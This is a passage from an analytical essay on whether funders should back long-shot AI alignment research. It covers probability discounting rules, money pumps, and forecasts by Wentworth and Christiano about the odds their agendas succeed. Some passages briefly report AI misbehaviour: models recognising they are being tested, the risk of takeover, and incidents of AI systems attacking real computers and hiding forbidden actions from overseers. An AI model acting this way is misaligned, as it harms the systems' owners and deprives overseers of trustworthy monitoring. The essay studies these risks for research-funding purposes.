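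Thorstad finds little reason to expect a short period of danger followed by near-total safety. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they rarely explain how that would cut the risk a thousandfold. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology, and that safety research can create dangers of its own. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, which is the argument that matters most for alignment.

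Tarsney thinks doubts like these reduce the stakes less than one would expect. Suppose a funder's best guess is that survival would lead to 10^17 future lives, but they think the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of those two figures is about five times the best guess. If the factor is 100 instead of ten, the average is about 50 times the best guess. Greater uncertainty of this kind raises the expected value because the higher figure dominates the average.

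The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give this hypothesis a probability below 0.1%. He also considers Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the universe could support 10^52 lives. Even a credence of one in a billion billion in a future of that size makes survival worth 10^34 lives in expectation. As Tarsney acknowledges, this reply relies on the fanatical side of expected value reasoning. Someone who doubts that a tiny credence in a vast payoff should decide what we do will also doubt that it should decide how much the future is worth.

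The table shows the smallest chance of preventing extinction at which spending $20 million would match the safe bet's 5,700 lives. Except in the first row, the calculations assume 10 billion lives per century or use the totals already given.

| What survival is worth | Lives at stake | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Constant risk of 20% per century | 50 billion | 1 in 9 million |
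| Two dangerous centuries, then 0.01% per century | 80 trillion | 1 in 14 billion |
| A billion years on Earth | 10^17 | 1 in 18 trillion |
| Tiny credence in 10^52 lives | 10^34 | About 1 in 10^30 |

### What this means for the grant

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the illustrative grant beats the safe bet in every row, including the one that counts only people alive today. A funder can make the grant without being a fanatic, and a ceiling on utility as low as the one above wouldn't rule it out. Tarsney also argues that uncertainty about the rest of the world's value often makes even cautious decision rules give the same answer as expected value.

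The disputes begin to matter when the odds are much worse. At a 1 in 100 million chance, the grant would save an expected 80 people alive today, far fewer than the safe bet. The figure would be 500 lives if the risk stayed at 20%, which is still too few, but 800,000 if two dangerous centuries were followed by safety. The decision would depend almost entirely on whether the danger is temporary, and evidence about the quality of the research would hardly affect it.

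At a probability of 1 in a trillion, even 80 trillion lives would not justify the grant. It would take something like a billion-year future. A funder who caps utility or ignores probabilities below some cut-off could reasonably refuse at that point. Anyone who funds it anyway is relying on fanaticism, and should expect the same argument to support any other project that someone claims could save the long-term future.

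## Ignoring small probabilities, grant by grant or across a portfolio

A funder who wants to refuse a 1-in-a-trillion grant without capping utility can use probability discounting, which treats any probability below some cut-off as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century as a solution to the St Petersburg game. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) sets out the cut-offs that later writers suggested and the different ways of applying them.

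### Where to put the cut-off

The naturalist Buffon thought people could ignore any probability below 1 in 10,000. That was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet set his threshold at 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old man's. He thought nobody would worry about that difference.

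The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a much lower cut-off, about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He would pay $50 to play the St Petersburg game, in which each possible flip adds $1 to the expected winnings, so in effect he ignores every flip after the fiftieth. Monton considers the cut-off "subjective within reason". He thinks people may choose different ones, but that 1 in 2 would be irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable. Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, argues that people may ignore small probabilities but don't have to.

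The illustrative grant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making the difference, which is ten times Buffon's cut-off and far above the other two. The pessimistic version uses Lewis's benchmark of 1 in a million, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs but 2 billion times Monton's. Lifland's estimate of 1 in 150,000, the most optimistic published figure for what $20 million can do, is just below Condorcet's cut-off.

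None of these cut-offs is much help to a funder who counts only people alive today. A $20 million grant with a 1-in-10,000 chance saves 800,000 lives in expectation, 140 times as many as the safe bet, yet Buffon's cut-off rules out any grant even slightly less likely to succeed. Condorcet's cut-off rules out grants that are nearly ten times as good as the safe bet. A grant at Monton's cut-off saves 0.000004 of a life in expectation, far less than the safe bet, so this funder would reject it anyway. Monton's cut-off matters only to funders who count vast numbers of future people.

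A cut-off also permits fanatical choices at probabilities just above it. Someone who uses Monton's figure and puts no limit on value must still prefer a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a good enough outcome to any guaranteed good. Kosonen notes that this seems no less objectionable than the same choice at a slightly lower probability, though making the cut-off vague might soften the problem.

### Unlikely outcomes and unlikely states

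The simplest method is to delete every outcome less likely than the cut-off, scale up the remaining probabilities to add to 1, and maximise expected value. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10% and the pessimistic version of the grant lowers it to 9.9999%. Catastrophe and survival are both far likelier than any reasonable cut-off, with or without the grant, so the funder deletes neither and counts the small reduction in full.

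This answer depends on how the funder describes the outcomes. Kosonen points out that "extinction" can be split into "extinction between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055", and so on for every other hour. Someone who applied Buffon's cut-off to such a list would ignore every entry, and so the entire 10% risk. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more familiar example, in which a driver ignores the chance of an accident in each successive inch of a trip to the shop.

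Deleting unlikely outcomes can also lead to a plainly worse choice. Suppose the cut-off is 3%. The first lottery offers a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100, and the second offers a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. The second is better, because it replaces a $10 prize with a $100 prize one time in a hundred. But after the $100 prizes are deleted and the remaining probabilities are rescaled, the first lottery is worth 0.50/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, and the second is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10, or $5.00.

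Another method is to ignore unlikely states of the world. Kosonen imagines Shivani, a donor with $10,000, who can either save about two lives by paying for mosquito nets or reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. Shivani compares each option with doing nothing. For AI safety, there are three possible states: the catastrophe happens whatever she does, her money prevents it, or it was never going to happen. If she ignores the second state because it is so unlikely, giving to AI safety looks the same as doing nothing, so she buys the nets.

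A funder who uses this method with Buffon's cut-off will ignore the reduction from 10% to 9.9999%, however many lives are at stake, because the state in which the grant matters has a probability of 1 in a million. This is close to what critics of long shots have in mind. But the result also depends on how the funder divides up the states. If each way a catastrophe could unfold counts as a separate state, all of them may fall below the cut-off even when the overall chance of making a difference is high. The method also picks the worse of the two lotteries.

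### Trimming the best and worst cases

Tail discounting avoids both faults. The funder ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and drops the extremes at each end, up to the cut-off. Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the result. If two options come out equal after trimming, the funder compares their full expected values and so picks the better lottery.

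With Buffon's cut-off, the funder drops the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01% of the probability distribution. If catastrophe is the worst outcome, trimming leaves a 9.99% risk without the grant and a 9.9899% risk with it. The difference is still 1 in a million because the grant changes the middle of the distribution, which the funder doesn't trim. The grant therefore counts for as much as it did before.

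Kosonen argues that trimming would usually not remove even a tiny risk of extinction. Extinction lies in the middle of the range of outcomes if there is a reasonable chance of worse futures, perhaps because suffering outweighs happiness, and a reasonable chance of better ones.

Trimming removes the very best futures, such as the settlement of other planets, if they are unlikely enough. Even without them, by Kosonen's estimate, Shivani's gift to AI safety would create more future lives than the nets would save, provided humanity could expect to last at least 265 years. Removing these futures makes no difference to a funder who counts only people alive today.

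Tail discounting therefore won't satisfy someone who objects to paying for tiny reductions in risk. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that it is as fanatical about such reductions as ordinary expected value. Kosonen describes a variant that ranks the changes an option makes compared with doing nothing. The pessimistic grant prevents a catastrophe in one case out of a million and changes nothing in the rest. That case is at the extreme end of the ranking, so a funder using Buffon's cut-off ignores it.

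### Comparing options percentile by percentile

Under quantile discounting, which Tarsney describes but doesn't endorse, a funder ignores small shifts in probability wherever they occur. The funder orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the options at every percentile. If one option is ahead only within a range of percentiles narrower than the cut-off, and the second is ahead over a wide enough range, the funder chooses the second, however large the first option's lead is within its narrow range.

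The safe bet beats the pessimistic grant by about 5,700 lives at nearly every percentile. The grant is ahead only between the 9.9999th and 10th percentiles, where humanity survives with the grant but not with the safe bet. That range has a probability of 1 in a million, so a funder who uses Buffon's cut-off takes the safe bet, however high the stakes. The ordinary illustrative grant is ahead over a range with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is too large to ignore under that cut-off, so the funder needs some other rule to choose.

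The drawback is circular preferences, like those of the person who traded boxes of lives until every box held what it had at the start. Cibinel (2023) argues that anyone who wants a precise form of probability discounting must accept either such circles or verdicts much like the fanatical ones they wanted to avoid. Letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't avoid this choice.

### A programme cut into a thousand grants

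Any rule that ignores small differences must also specify which options are being compared. Suppose a $1 billion alignment programme has a 1-in-500 chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive. It would save 16 million lives in expectation, compared with about 286,000 if the money went to the safe bet. The programme's chance of success is well above even Buffon's cut-off, so that rule would not exclude it.

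Suppose the funder divides the programme into 1,000 grants of $1 million, each contributing equally. Each grant has a 1-in-500,000 chance of making the difference, which is 50 times below Buffon's cut-off. If the funder checks the grants individually, it will reject all of them, even though it would accept the programme as a whole. Each rejected grant would have saved 16,000 lives in expectation, compared with 286 if the same money were spent on the safe bet.

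If a funder ignores any chance of success below 1 in 10,000, an applicant who understood the rule could ask for $50 million, which buys exactly that chance, while someone who asked for $49 million for the same research would get nothing. Funders who maximise expected value don't have this problem, because they count small chances, and a thousand chances of 1 in 500,000 add up to 1 in 500.

A lower cut-off has the same problem once the budget is divided into smaller pieces. According to an estimate that Kosonen cites, NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which tracks objects near the Earth, lowered the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 2 quadrillion for every $100 spent. At that rate, someone who applied Monton's cut-off, which is also 1 in 2 quadrillion, to every $50 of the budget would have cancelled the survey.

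### Judging the collective

Kosonen describes a case in which an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth. Many people each control a defence system that has a tiny chance of stopping it, and launching is a small sacrifice for whoever does it. If enough people launch, one of the systems will probably work. But if each person ignores their own tiny chance, nobody launches and the asteroid hits. Rethink Priorities describes a version by the philosopher Richard Chappell in which a billion people each have a missile with an independent 1-in-a-billion chance of success, and all of them ignore probabilities below 1 in 100 million. If they all fired, the chance of at least one hit would be about 63%.

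One way to avoid this problem is to ask whether the whole group has more than a negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen considers several justifications for this. A group might have a duty to act, which gives each member a reason to do their part. A person might help bring about a result without being decisive, as a vote contributes to a landslide. Another justification is that people should follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone accepted it. Finally, under evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, a person's choice can be evidence of what similar people will do.

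For AI, the group is everyone who pays for safety work. Kosonen cautiously estimates that $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, which she considers large enough to count. That cut narrowly passes Condorcet's test but fails Buffon's. Using the experts' 5% estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, the cut would be 1 in 2,000, which passes both. So judging the group's work as a whole doesn't guarantee that it will count.

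The method also requires the separate chances to be independent, or nearly so. A vast crowd paying Bostrom's mugger would have no better chance of a payoff than one person, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Alignment grants that depend on the same doubtful assumption have a milder form of this problem.

A commenter on the EA Forum's *Summary* of this argument objects that a funder controls only its own grant. If the other 999 grants will go ahead anyway, refusing the last one changes the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 500,000. If they won't, it doesn't matter that the grant would have belonged to an impressive programme. Someone who judges acts by their effects has no obvious reason to care how much other people's choices change the probability. The commenter accepts that following a rule everyone could adopt is compatible with utilitarianism, but doubts there is a strong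 reason to do so, because nobody chooses which rules others follow.

The collective method has its own odd results. It implies that a person with the only missile on Earth shouldn't fire it, but should if enough other people have one. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. If the group excludes future generations, people alive today and their descendants could each ignore small chances that together would have saved them.

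Kosonen concludes that probability discounting doesn't defeat the case for reducing existential risk. If people should assess their efforts collectively, discounting doesn't rule out the work. If they shouldn't, discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid, which makes it implausible. The second argument is less secure, since a committed discounter could accept that individuals who each act reasonably will sometimes produce a terrible result together.

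### Judging one funder's choices together

Monton and Smith argue that a person should judge their own similar choices over time together, and ignore a small probability only if the combined probability is also below the cut-off. A funder who controls all 1,000 grants then can't reject them individually, because together they add up to a 1-in-500 chance. This also meets the commenter's objection, since the funder makes all of those choices itself.

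In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao uses a similar idea to reject any departure from expected value. Zhao argues that if people considered the whole series of decisions each one belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. The argument is more persuasive for mosquito nets than for alignment, where thousands of grants may bear on one catastrophe and the whole series can still achieve nothing.

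The funder must also decide how long a series of grants to evaluate. At Todd's average rate, Open Philanthropy's alignment grants for 2025 would together have about a 1-in-30,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is below Buffon's cut-off. Ten years of giving at that level would have about a 1-in-3,000 chance, which is above it. The least arbitrary choice is to count everything the funder expects to give over its lifetime, because any shorter period could be shortened further.

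Even so, the rule has a strange result for small donors. At the same rate, someone who gives $10,000 a year for 40 years buys a 1-in-25-million chance. Under Buffon's cut-off, this donor should ignore work that the large funder should support, although a dollar from either does the same good.

### Paying to remove an option

Probability discounting also leaves people open to money pumps, sequences of choices that each seem reasonable but together bring a sure loss. Kosonen considers this perhaps the most serious difficulty for every version of discounting. It happens because putting a gamble inside a larger gamble lowers the probabilities of its outcomes, which can push them below the cut-off.

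Suppose a funder uses Buffon's cut-off and is waiting for the results of a preliminary study. The study has a 1-in-100 chance of showing how to begin a new agenda. If it does, the funder can spend $20 million either on the agenda, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, or on the safe bet.

Before the results arrive, a plan to fund the agenda has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, so the funder ignores it. A plan to choose the safe bet has a 1-in-100 chance of saving 5,700 lives, or 57 lives in expectation, so the funder prefers it. But if the study succeeds, the agenda's chance will be 1 in 1,000, which is above the cut-off, and the funder will choose the agenda. Since the funder can predict this, it should be willing to pay up to about $200,000 now to have someone remove the agenda as an option, even though it could get the same result for free by choosing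 the safe bet after the results arrive.

Monton and Smith assume that rational people can commit themselves to future choices, so the funder could resolve to choose the safe bet. But after a successful study, keeping that resolution would mean turning down an agenda that passes the funder's own test. Expected-value maximisers also face a money pump, but it requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes. The funder's money pump arises from a study and a follow-up grant, which is how a sensible funder of long shots would proceed.

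### Rounding down where the evidence runs out

Rethink Priorities would replace the fixed cut-off with a test of where the small probability comes from. A fair roulette wheel has a known chance of landing on red, 18 in 38. In an unfamiliar casino, a player who thinks the wheel is equally likely to be fair or rigged to land only on black should put the chance of red at about 24%. That figure partly reflects the player's ignorance. Many of the tiny probabilities in arguments about the future reflect ignorance almost entirely, and Rethink Priorities would let people round down only probabilities of that kind.

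With a ruler marked only in centimetres, you can tell that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. In the same way, the evidence for a remote possibility may be too coarse to distinguish a probability of 1 in a billion from zero, so a person who treats it as zero isn't contradicting the evidence. But in Chappell's missile case the 1-in-a-billion chance is known, so everyone should count it and fire.

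This deals with several objections to a fixed cut-off. The quality of the evidence determines where rounding begins, so nobody has to pick a number like 1 in 144,768. The principles of good choice also stay the same at every probability, but below the point where rounding begins, people lack the information they need to follow them.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges two weaknesses in rounding down small probabilities. First, suppose the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of working is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Firing it for nothing wastes some money, while failing to fire could let everyone die, so a defender of rounding down has good reason to choose a higher figure from the range. Second, if people always give some credence to a theory on which an event is impossible, their range will always include zero, and they could round down whenever they liked.

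To justify rounding the illustrative grant down to zero, a sceptic has to show that the evidence can't distinguish at least one of its three probabilities from zero, since the three are multiplied together. Long odds alone aren't enough. A sceptic could start with the lack of any practical success for theories like MIRI's. That case would be harder to make against an agenda whose method already works on existing models.

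### Which unit each rule can defend

The table shows how a funder would treat a reduction in risk from 10% to 9.9999% under each rule, with Buffon's 1 in 10,000 as the threshold where a rule needs one.

| Rule | Treatment of the cut | Unit the rule can defend |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore unlikely outcomes | Counts in full, unless the funder lists catastrophes in great detail | None, because the answer depends on the description |
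| Ignore unlikely states | Ignored | The funder's whole portfolio, if there is a fixed way to describe the states |
| Trim the tails | Counts in full | Any, because splitting the work doesn't affect whether it counts |
| Trim changes from doing nothing | Ignored | The funder's whole portfolio |
| Quantile discounting | Ignored | The funder's whole portfolio |
| Round down where evidence is too coarse | Depends on the evidence | The agenda or programme that the evidence is about |

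A rule that ignores small differences cannot justifiably be applied to each grant separately, because the size of a grant is an administrative choice. Applying it to the funder's whole portfolio is easier to defend, since the portfolio contains everything the funder controls. Applying it to the whole field is reasonable for funders who decide together, or for a government that sets the budget for all of them. A funder acting alone can apply it to the field only by accepting one of the arguments for judging funders as a group.

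Rounding down applies to whatever the evidence describes, whether that is one grant or a whole programme. Nobody will ever have direct evidence that distinguishes a $1 million grant's 1-in-500,000 chance from zero. But a funder might have evidence that the $1 billion programme could work, and could then credit each grant with a thousandth of the programme's chance. If the evidence can't distinguish the programme's chance from zero, the funder may round down the whole programme, however it is divided into grants.

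## Where the stated odds of success come from

A funder who wants to rely on the illustrative grant's 5% chance of technical success needs to know what supports it, as does a sceptic who wants to round it down to zero. Few ambitious agendas have a published estimate, and those that exist usually come from the person leading the work. John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have both explained theirs in enough detail for outsiders to criticise the reasoning.

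### Wentworth's better-than-even odds

Wentworth is an alignment researcher who wants a general theory of agency that explains what it takes for any system, from a bacterium to a company, to have goals and a picture of the world. In *The Plan* (2021), he gave his agenda a "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". He meant that researchers would clear up their confusion about agency, then build an AI that correctly learned and pursued human values, before someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI) that killed everyone. AGI is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His median guess, which he called a gut estimate, was that it was 10 to 15 years away.

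Wentworth compared testing and refining existing alignment methods to extending the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon. He expected that within about five years the field would know which questions to ask and have the tools to answer them, and that progress would then speed up. He based this forecast on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and on a feeling for how close the right ideas were.

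He explained the 50% a year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022). His gut feeling had been that the plan would take eight years, three for the core concepts and five for making the theory work in practice, which would have left a comfortable margin before AGI arrived. He put the odds only a little above even to allow for the delays and nasty surprises that such projects usually meet.

By then he was slightly more optimistic, and he had also changed what counted as success. Human values were still the long-term target, but an early AGI might aim at something easier, such as accepting correction from people. His 2021 and 2022 odds are therefore for slightly different outcomes.

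The 2022 update also included some evidence about his forecasting. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of the year, which "basically didn't happen". He gave a 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one or two years. By the end of 2024, he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach, and his probability of a good outcome was "definitely below 50%". One missed forecast at 40% is little evidence about a forecaster's skill, but much of his earlier optimism had depended on the field converging.

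His own results had gone better than he would have expected in 2020. But he and his collaborator estimated that they needed to become three or four times as productive to be on track, and they had spent several months on an image editor and learned almost nothing from it. He also now had two deadlines instead of one. He thought it more likely that people were overexcited about the new reasoning models, in which case he expected AGI in about ten years. If they weren't, he expected AI that could improve itself in two or three years. Progress since then has been much closer to the shorter timeline.

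*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives no odds of success. In it, Wentworth describes the search for the next major result as "wide open, very exploratory". One reader commented that progress looked slow compared with how close Wentworth had said he was.

### Christiano's 10%

Christiano returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had founded. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI became so capable that ARC's human researchers no longer mattered. The goals are methods that automatically explain why a neural network trained on real-world data behaves as it does, and that can answer questions about its behaviour that testing can't settle.

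He also put a 20–30% chance on existing alignment and control methods breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. This is an estimate of how much the world may need a new approach, not of whether ARC can supply one. One critic objected that existing methods already fail to align today's systems, but those failures don't count under Christiano's definition. He also didn't think the other 70–80% of cases were safe, since developers might have workable methods and apply them badly.

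Christiano thought ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is 0.4 percentage points, or 1 in 250. Multiplying the 25% chance of needing a new approach by the 10% chance of finding one gives 2.5%, which overstates the probability that ARC makes the difference. Existing methods could fail without a takeover following, someone else might find what ARC would have found, and even full success would leave some risk.

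If a takeover killed everyone, a 1-in-250 chance of preventing it would save an expected 32 million of the people alive today. ARC's work could then cost $112 billion and still match the safe bet. If Christiano's estimate were a thousand times too high, the work could cost $112 million and still match the safe bet.

### Agendas without a number

The best-known estimate of the odds of success for MIRI's highly reliable agent design is Dewey's 10%, which came from a funder rather than from MIRI. Advocates of provable safety want mathematical guarantees that an AI will stay within set limits. They have mostly argued that such guarantees are feasible, without estimating the odds of getting them in time.

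Supporters of ambitious interpretability, the attempt to fully understand the inner workings of neural networks, often describe their chances in words rather than numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that several breakthroughs had convinced him the field was "on the right track". A reader can't use a phrase like that in an expected-value calculation or check later whether it was accurate.

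Outsiders sometimes estimate the odds when the researchers haven't. The pseudonymous forecaster tailcalled set up a prediction market on whether Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the concepts that any intelligent system would supposedly arrive at, would achieve "something important" within four years. At one point the market's probability was 27%. Achieving something important is much easier than solving alignment, though the market's outcome depended on one person's judgement.

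| Source of the figure | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey, 2017 | About 10% | A mature theory of agent design significantly helps people build aligned AI |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Above 50% | The plan works before AGI kills everyone |
| Wentworth, 2022 | Slightly higher | The same, with easier early targets allowed |
| Wentworth, end of 2024 | Below 50% | A good outcome |
| Wentworth, 2025 | None given | |
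| Prediction market, before October 2026 | 27% | One judge finds that natural abstractions research achieved something important |
| Christiano, 2026 | About 10% | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time |
| Christiano, 2026 | 20–30% | Existing methods break down |
| Christiano, 2026 | 0.4 percentage points | ARC's work lowers the risk of a takeover |

Only Christiano's last figure is a difference probability, so a funder can't compare it directly with Wentworth's 50%.

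### What ARC's plan needs

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is one ARC researcher's personal account of the organisation's plan. Developers usually judge a model by running it on sample inputs. Such tests can miss a rare disaster, especially if the model recognises that it is being tested. ARC wants to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers would record each new structure as it forms in the weights during training, and use these records to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. They would then train the model to lower that estimate.

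The researcher illustrates the idea with a question about whole numbers. Each number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 100 numbers and finds 55 with an even count, sampling gives an estimate of 0.1, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble these 100. An estimator of ARC's kind starts from the presumption that the scores cancel out, and uses each checked number only to replace the presumed score for that number. The checked scores add up to 10, so the estimated average is 10 divided by a billion, which is practically zero. The presumption would fail if the scores had a hidden pattern, but ARC is betting that an explanation of the pattern would then exist and could be used to correct the estimate.

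The plan has four necessary ingredients and one optional one.

| Ingredient | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that predict a network's behaviour from its weights | One for simple networks with random weights is more efficient than sampling, on average |
| Tools that identify structure as training creates it | "Half-baked thoughts", and no non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
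| A way to handle real-world inputs | Very little work, though the problem is now a series of bounded technical questions |
| A precise definition of the behaviour to reward | The most neglected part, with no chance of testing it for years |
| A way to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and it is mostly on hold |

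So far, only the work on estimators has produced much, and ARC's best result is for networks with random weights. Training makes weights far from random, so on trained networks the estimators will depend on tools for finding structure, which hardly exist. The researcher writes that continued failure to find good small examples "will be a huge red flag". Christiano concedes that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it has studied.

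Christiano sees the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. His evidence is that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising computational result they have studied closely. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network. If, for illustration, the first bet has a 90% chance of being right and the second 40%, the chance that both are right is 36%. His overall estimate of 10% then implies about a 28% chance that everything else works out, including finishing in time.

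Even complete success might not be enough. One reader of Christiano's announcement argued that a perfect explanation of what a network computes wouldn't show which computations amount to manipulation and which to helpful advice, because that depends on what people meant and the situation they were in. This is the fourth ingredient again, and ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

### Multiplying the stages

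A natural way to check Christiano's 10% is to estimate the odds of each stage and multiply them. The figures below are invented for illustration. The middle column shows the odds a cautious outsider might give each stage considered separately. The last column shows the odds of each stage assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Stage | Judged separately | Judged given earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
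| Estimators work on the kinds of network that developers use | 60% | 60% |
| Tools find the structure in trained networks | 30% | 35% |
| The method handles real-world inputs | 60% | 80% |
| Researchers find something suitable to align to | 50% | 80% |
| Everything is ready in time | 50% | 75% |
| All five | 2.7% | 10% |

Every figure in the middle column looks reasonable, but the total is barely a quarter of Christiano's. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which listing enough things that must happen first can make almost any event look improbable. He mainly objects that people don't really imagine the earlier stages succeeding before they judge the next one. They also hesitate to give any stage a probability of 95% or 99%, and they overlook ways of reaching the goal that skip a stage.

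The standard example is Donald Trump's run for the Republican nomination. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. That multiplies to 1 in 64, and Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. One upset doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but 50% was too low for the fifth and sixth stages, because a candidate who has survived four is stronger than he looked at the start.

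The same holds for ARC. If its tools could find the structure in large trained networks, they would attract a lot of money and researchers, and work on real-world inputs would speed up. The ARC researcher suspects that if the tools work at all, they could train a model towards any of the leading candidate alignment targets. Both points support the higher figures in the last column. Wentworth made a related point about his own odds in 2021. He had described two ways the field might mature, and said that some of his confidence came from variations on them and from entirely different routes.

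But a longer list of stages isn't always a sign of bias. People who design a plan tend to know its intended steps better than the ways it could go wrong, and a stage nobody has thought of lowers the true odds but not the calculated ones. ARC's own list doesn't include persuading developers to use the method. Forecasters can avoid both mistakes by judging each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, then looking for missing stages and alternative routes.

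The illustrative grant's three factors need the same treatment. The 20% chance that a working result is ready in time and used should assume that the agenda has worked. If the funder based that figure on alignment papers in general, it is probably too low, since developers ignore most papers but might use a solution. Raising it to 40% would double the probability that the grant makes a difference, to 1 in 500.

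### What can support a number

Breaking a forecast into stages shows people where they disagree, though it adds no evidence about any of the stages. Two people who put ARC's chance of success at 10% and 1% might agree about everything except whether networks are as easy to explain as they are to train. They could look for an experiment that bears on that question.

A forecaster's past record is better evidence, if the record exists. In 2022, Open Philanthropy published scores for several hundred forecasts its staff had made about their own grants. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as staff predicted, and they were somewhat more accurate than answering 50% to every question. This is a reason to trust the staff about whether a grantee will publish or hire as planned, but a much weaker reason to trust them about whether a theory of neural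 networks will work, because the scored forecasts were mostly about ordinary events a few years away.

Checking the accuracy of long-shot forecasts requires many outcomes. If a forecaster gives each of thirty independent agendas a 10% chance and all thirty fail, that outcome had only about a 4% chance, so the forecaster was probably too optimistic. At 5% each, thirty failures would have had a 21% chance and would be weak evidence against the forecast. Alignment has far fewer than thirty completed agendas. A single failure hardly distinguishes a true 10% from a true 1%, because an agenda fails 90% of the time in one case and 99% in the other. A single success would favour the 10% by ten to one, but it would come after the funder needed the forecast.

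Agendas can make up for this by committing to smaller results by set dates. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. This is more useful to a funder than the 10%, because it would let the funder pay in stages, as mineral explorers do. In 2021 Wentworth set himself only a loose milestone, and when a practical result failed, there was always another theoretical one to pursue.

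Results so far are evidence only about the parts of a research bet that they test. ARC's estimator for random networks raises the odds that the first stage of ARC's plan will succeed, but has little effect on the odds of the later stages. Wentworth similarly reported in 2022 that theory was moving faster than expected and practice slower, and noted that this could be a warning sign that a theory was losing touch with reality.

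Disagreement among people who have studied an agenda shows how far the evidence is from settling whether it will work. An alignment researcher who spent time on Wentworth's mathematics admired his ambition but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming." Such a review deserves a lot of weight from readers whose views of the agenda come mostly from its author. People choose to lead an agenda partly because they are unusually hopeful about it, so a leader's estimate of its odds is likely to be high even when it is sincere. Critics have biases too, but those who have done the reading usually don't have careers that depend on the agenda's success.

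### Anthropic's change of course

Researchers also reveal something about the odds they assign when they change what they work on. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year and that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

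Lindsey gives several reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers can learn less from their written reasoning. After several incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions, investigators need to find out what the models were "thinking".

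Only the first reason makes complete explanation less likely to succeed. The others make alternative work more valuable, and a team could have moved for those reasons alone without changing its estimate of the odds. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of lower odds than it first appears.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems on the path to safe AI and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's study of whether one of its models detected that it was being tested. The two teams follow each other's work and both belong to companies with models to release, so their moves shouldn't count as independent verdicts.

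Other specialists have become more hopeful. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread their early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the networks very hard to interpret. Cammarata attributes that evidence to ordinary flaws in the design of one early image model and in the tools for studying it. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer. After standard design improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

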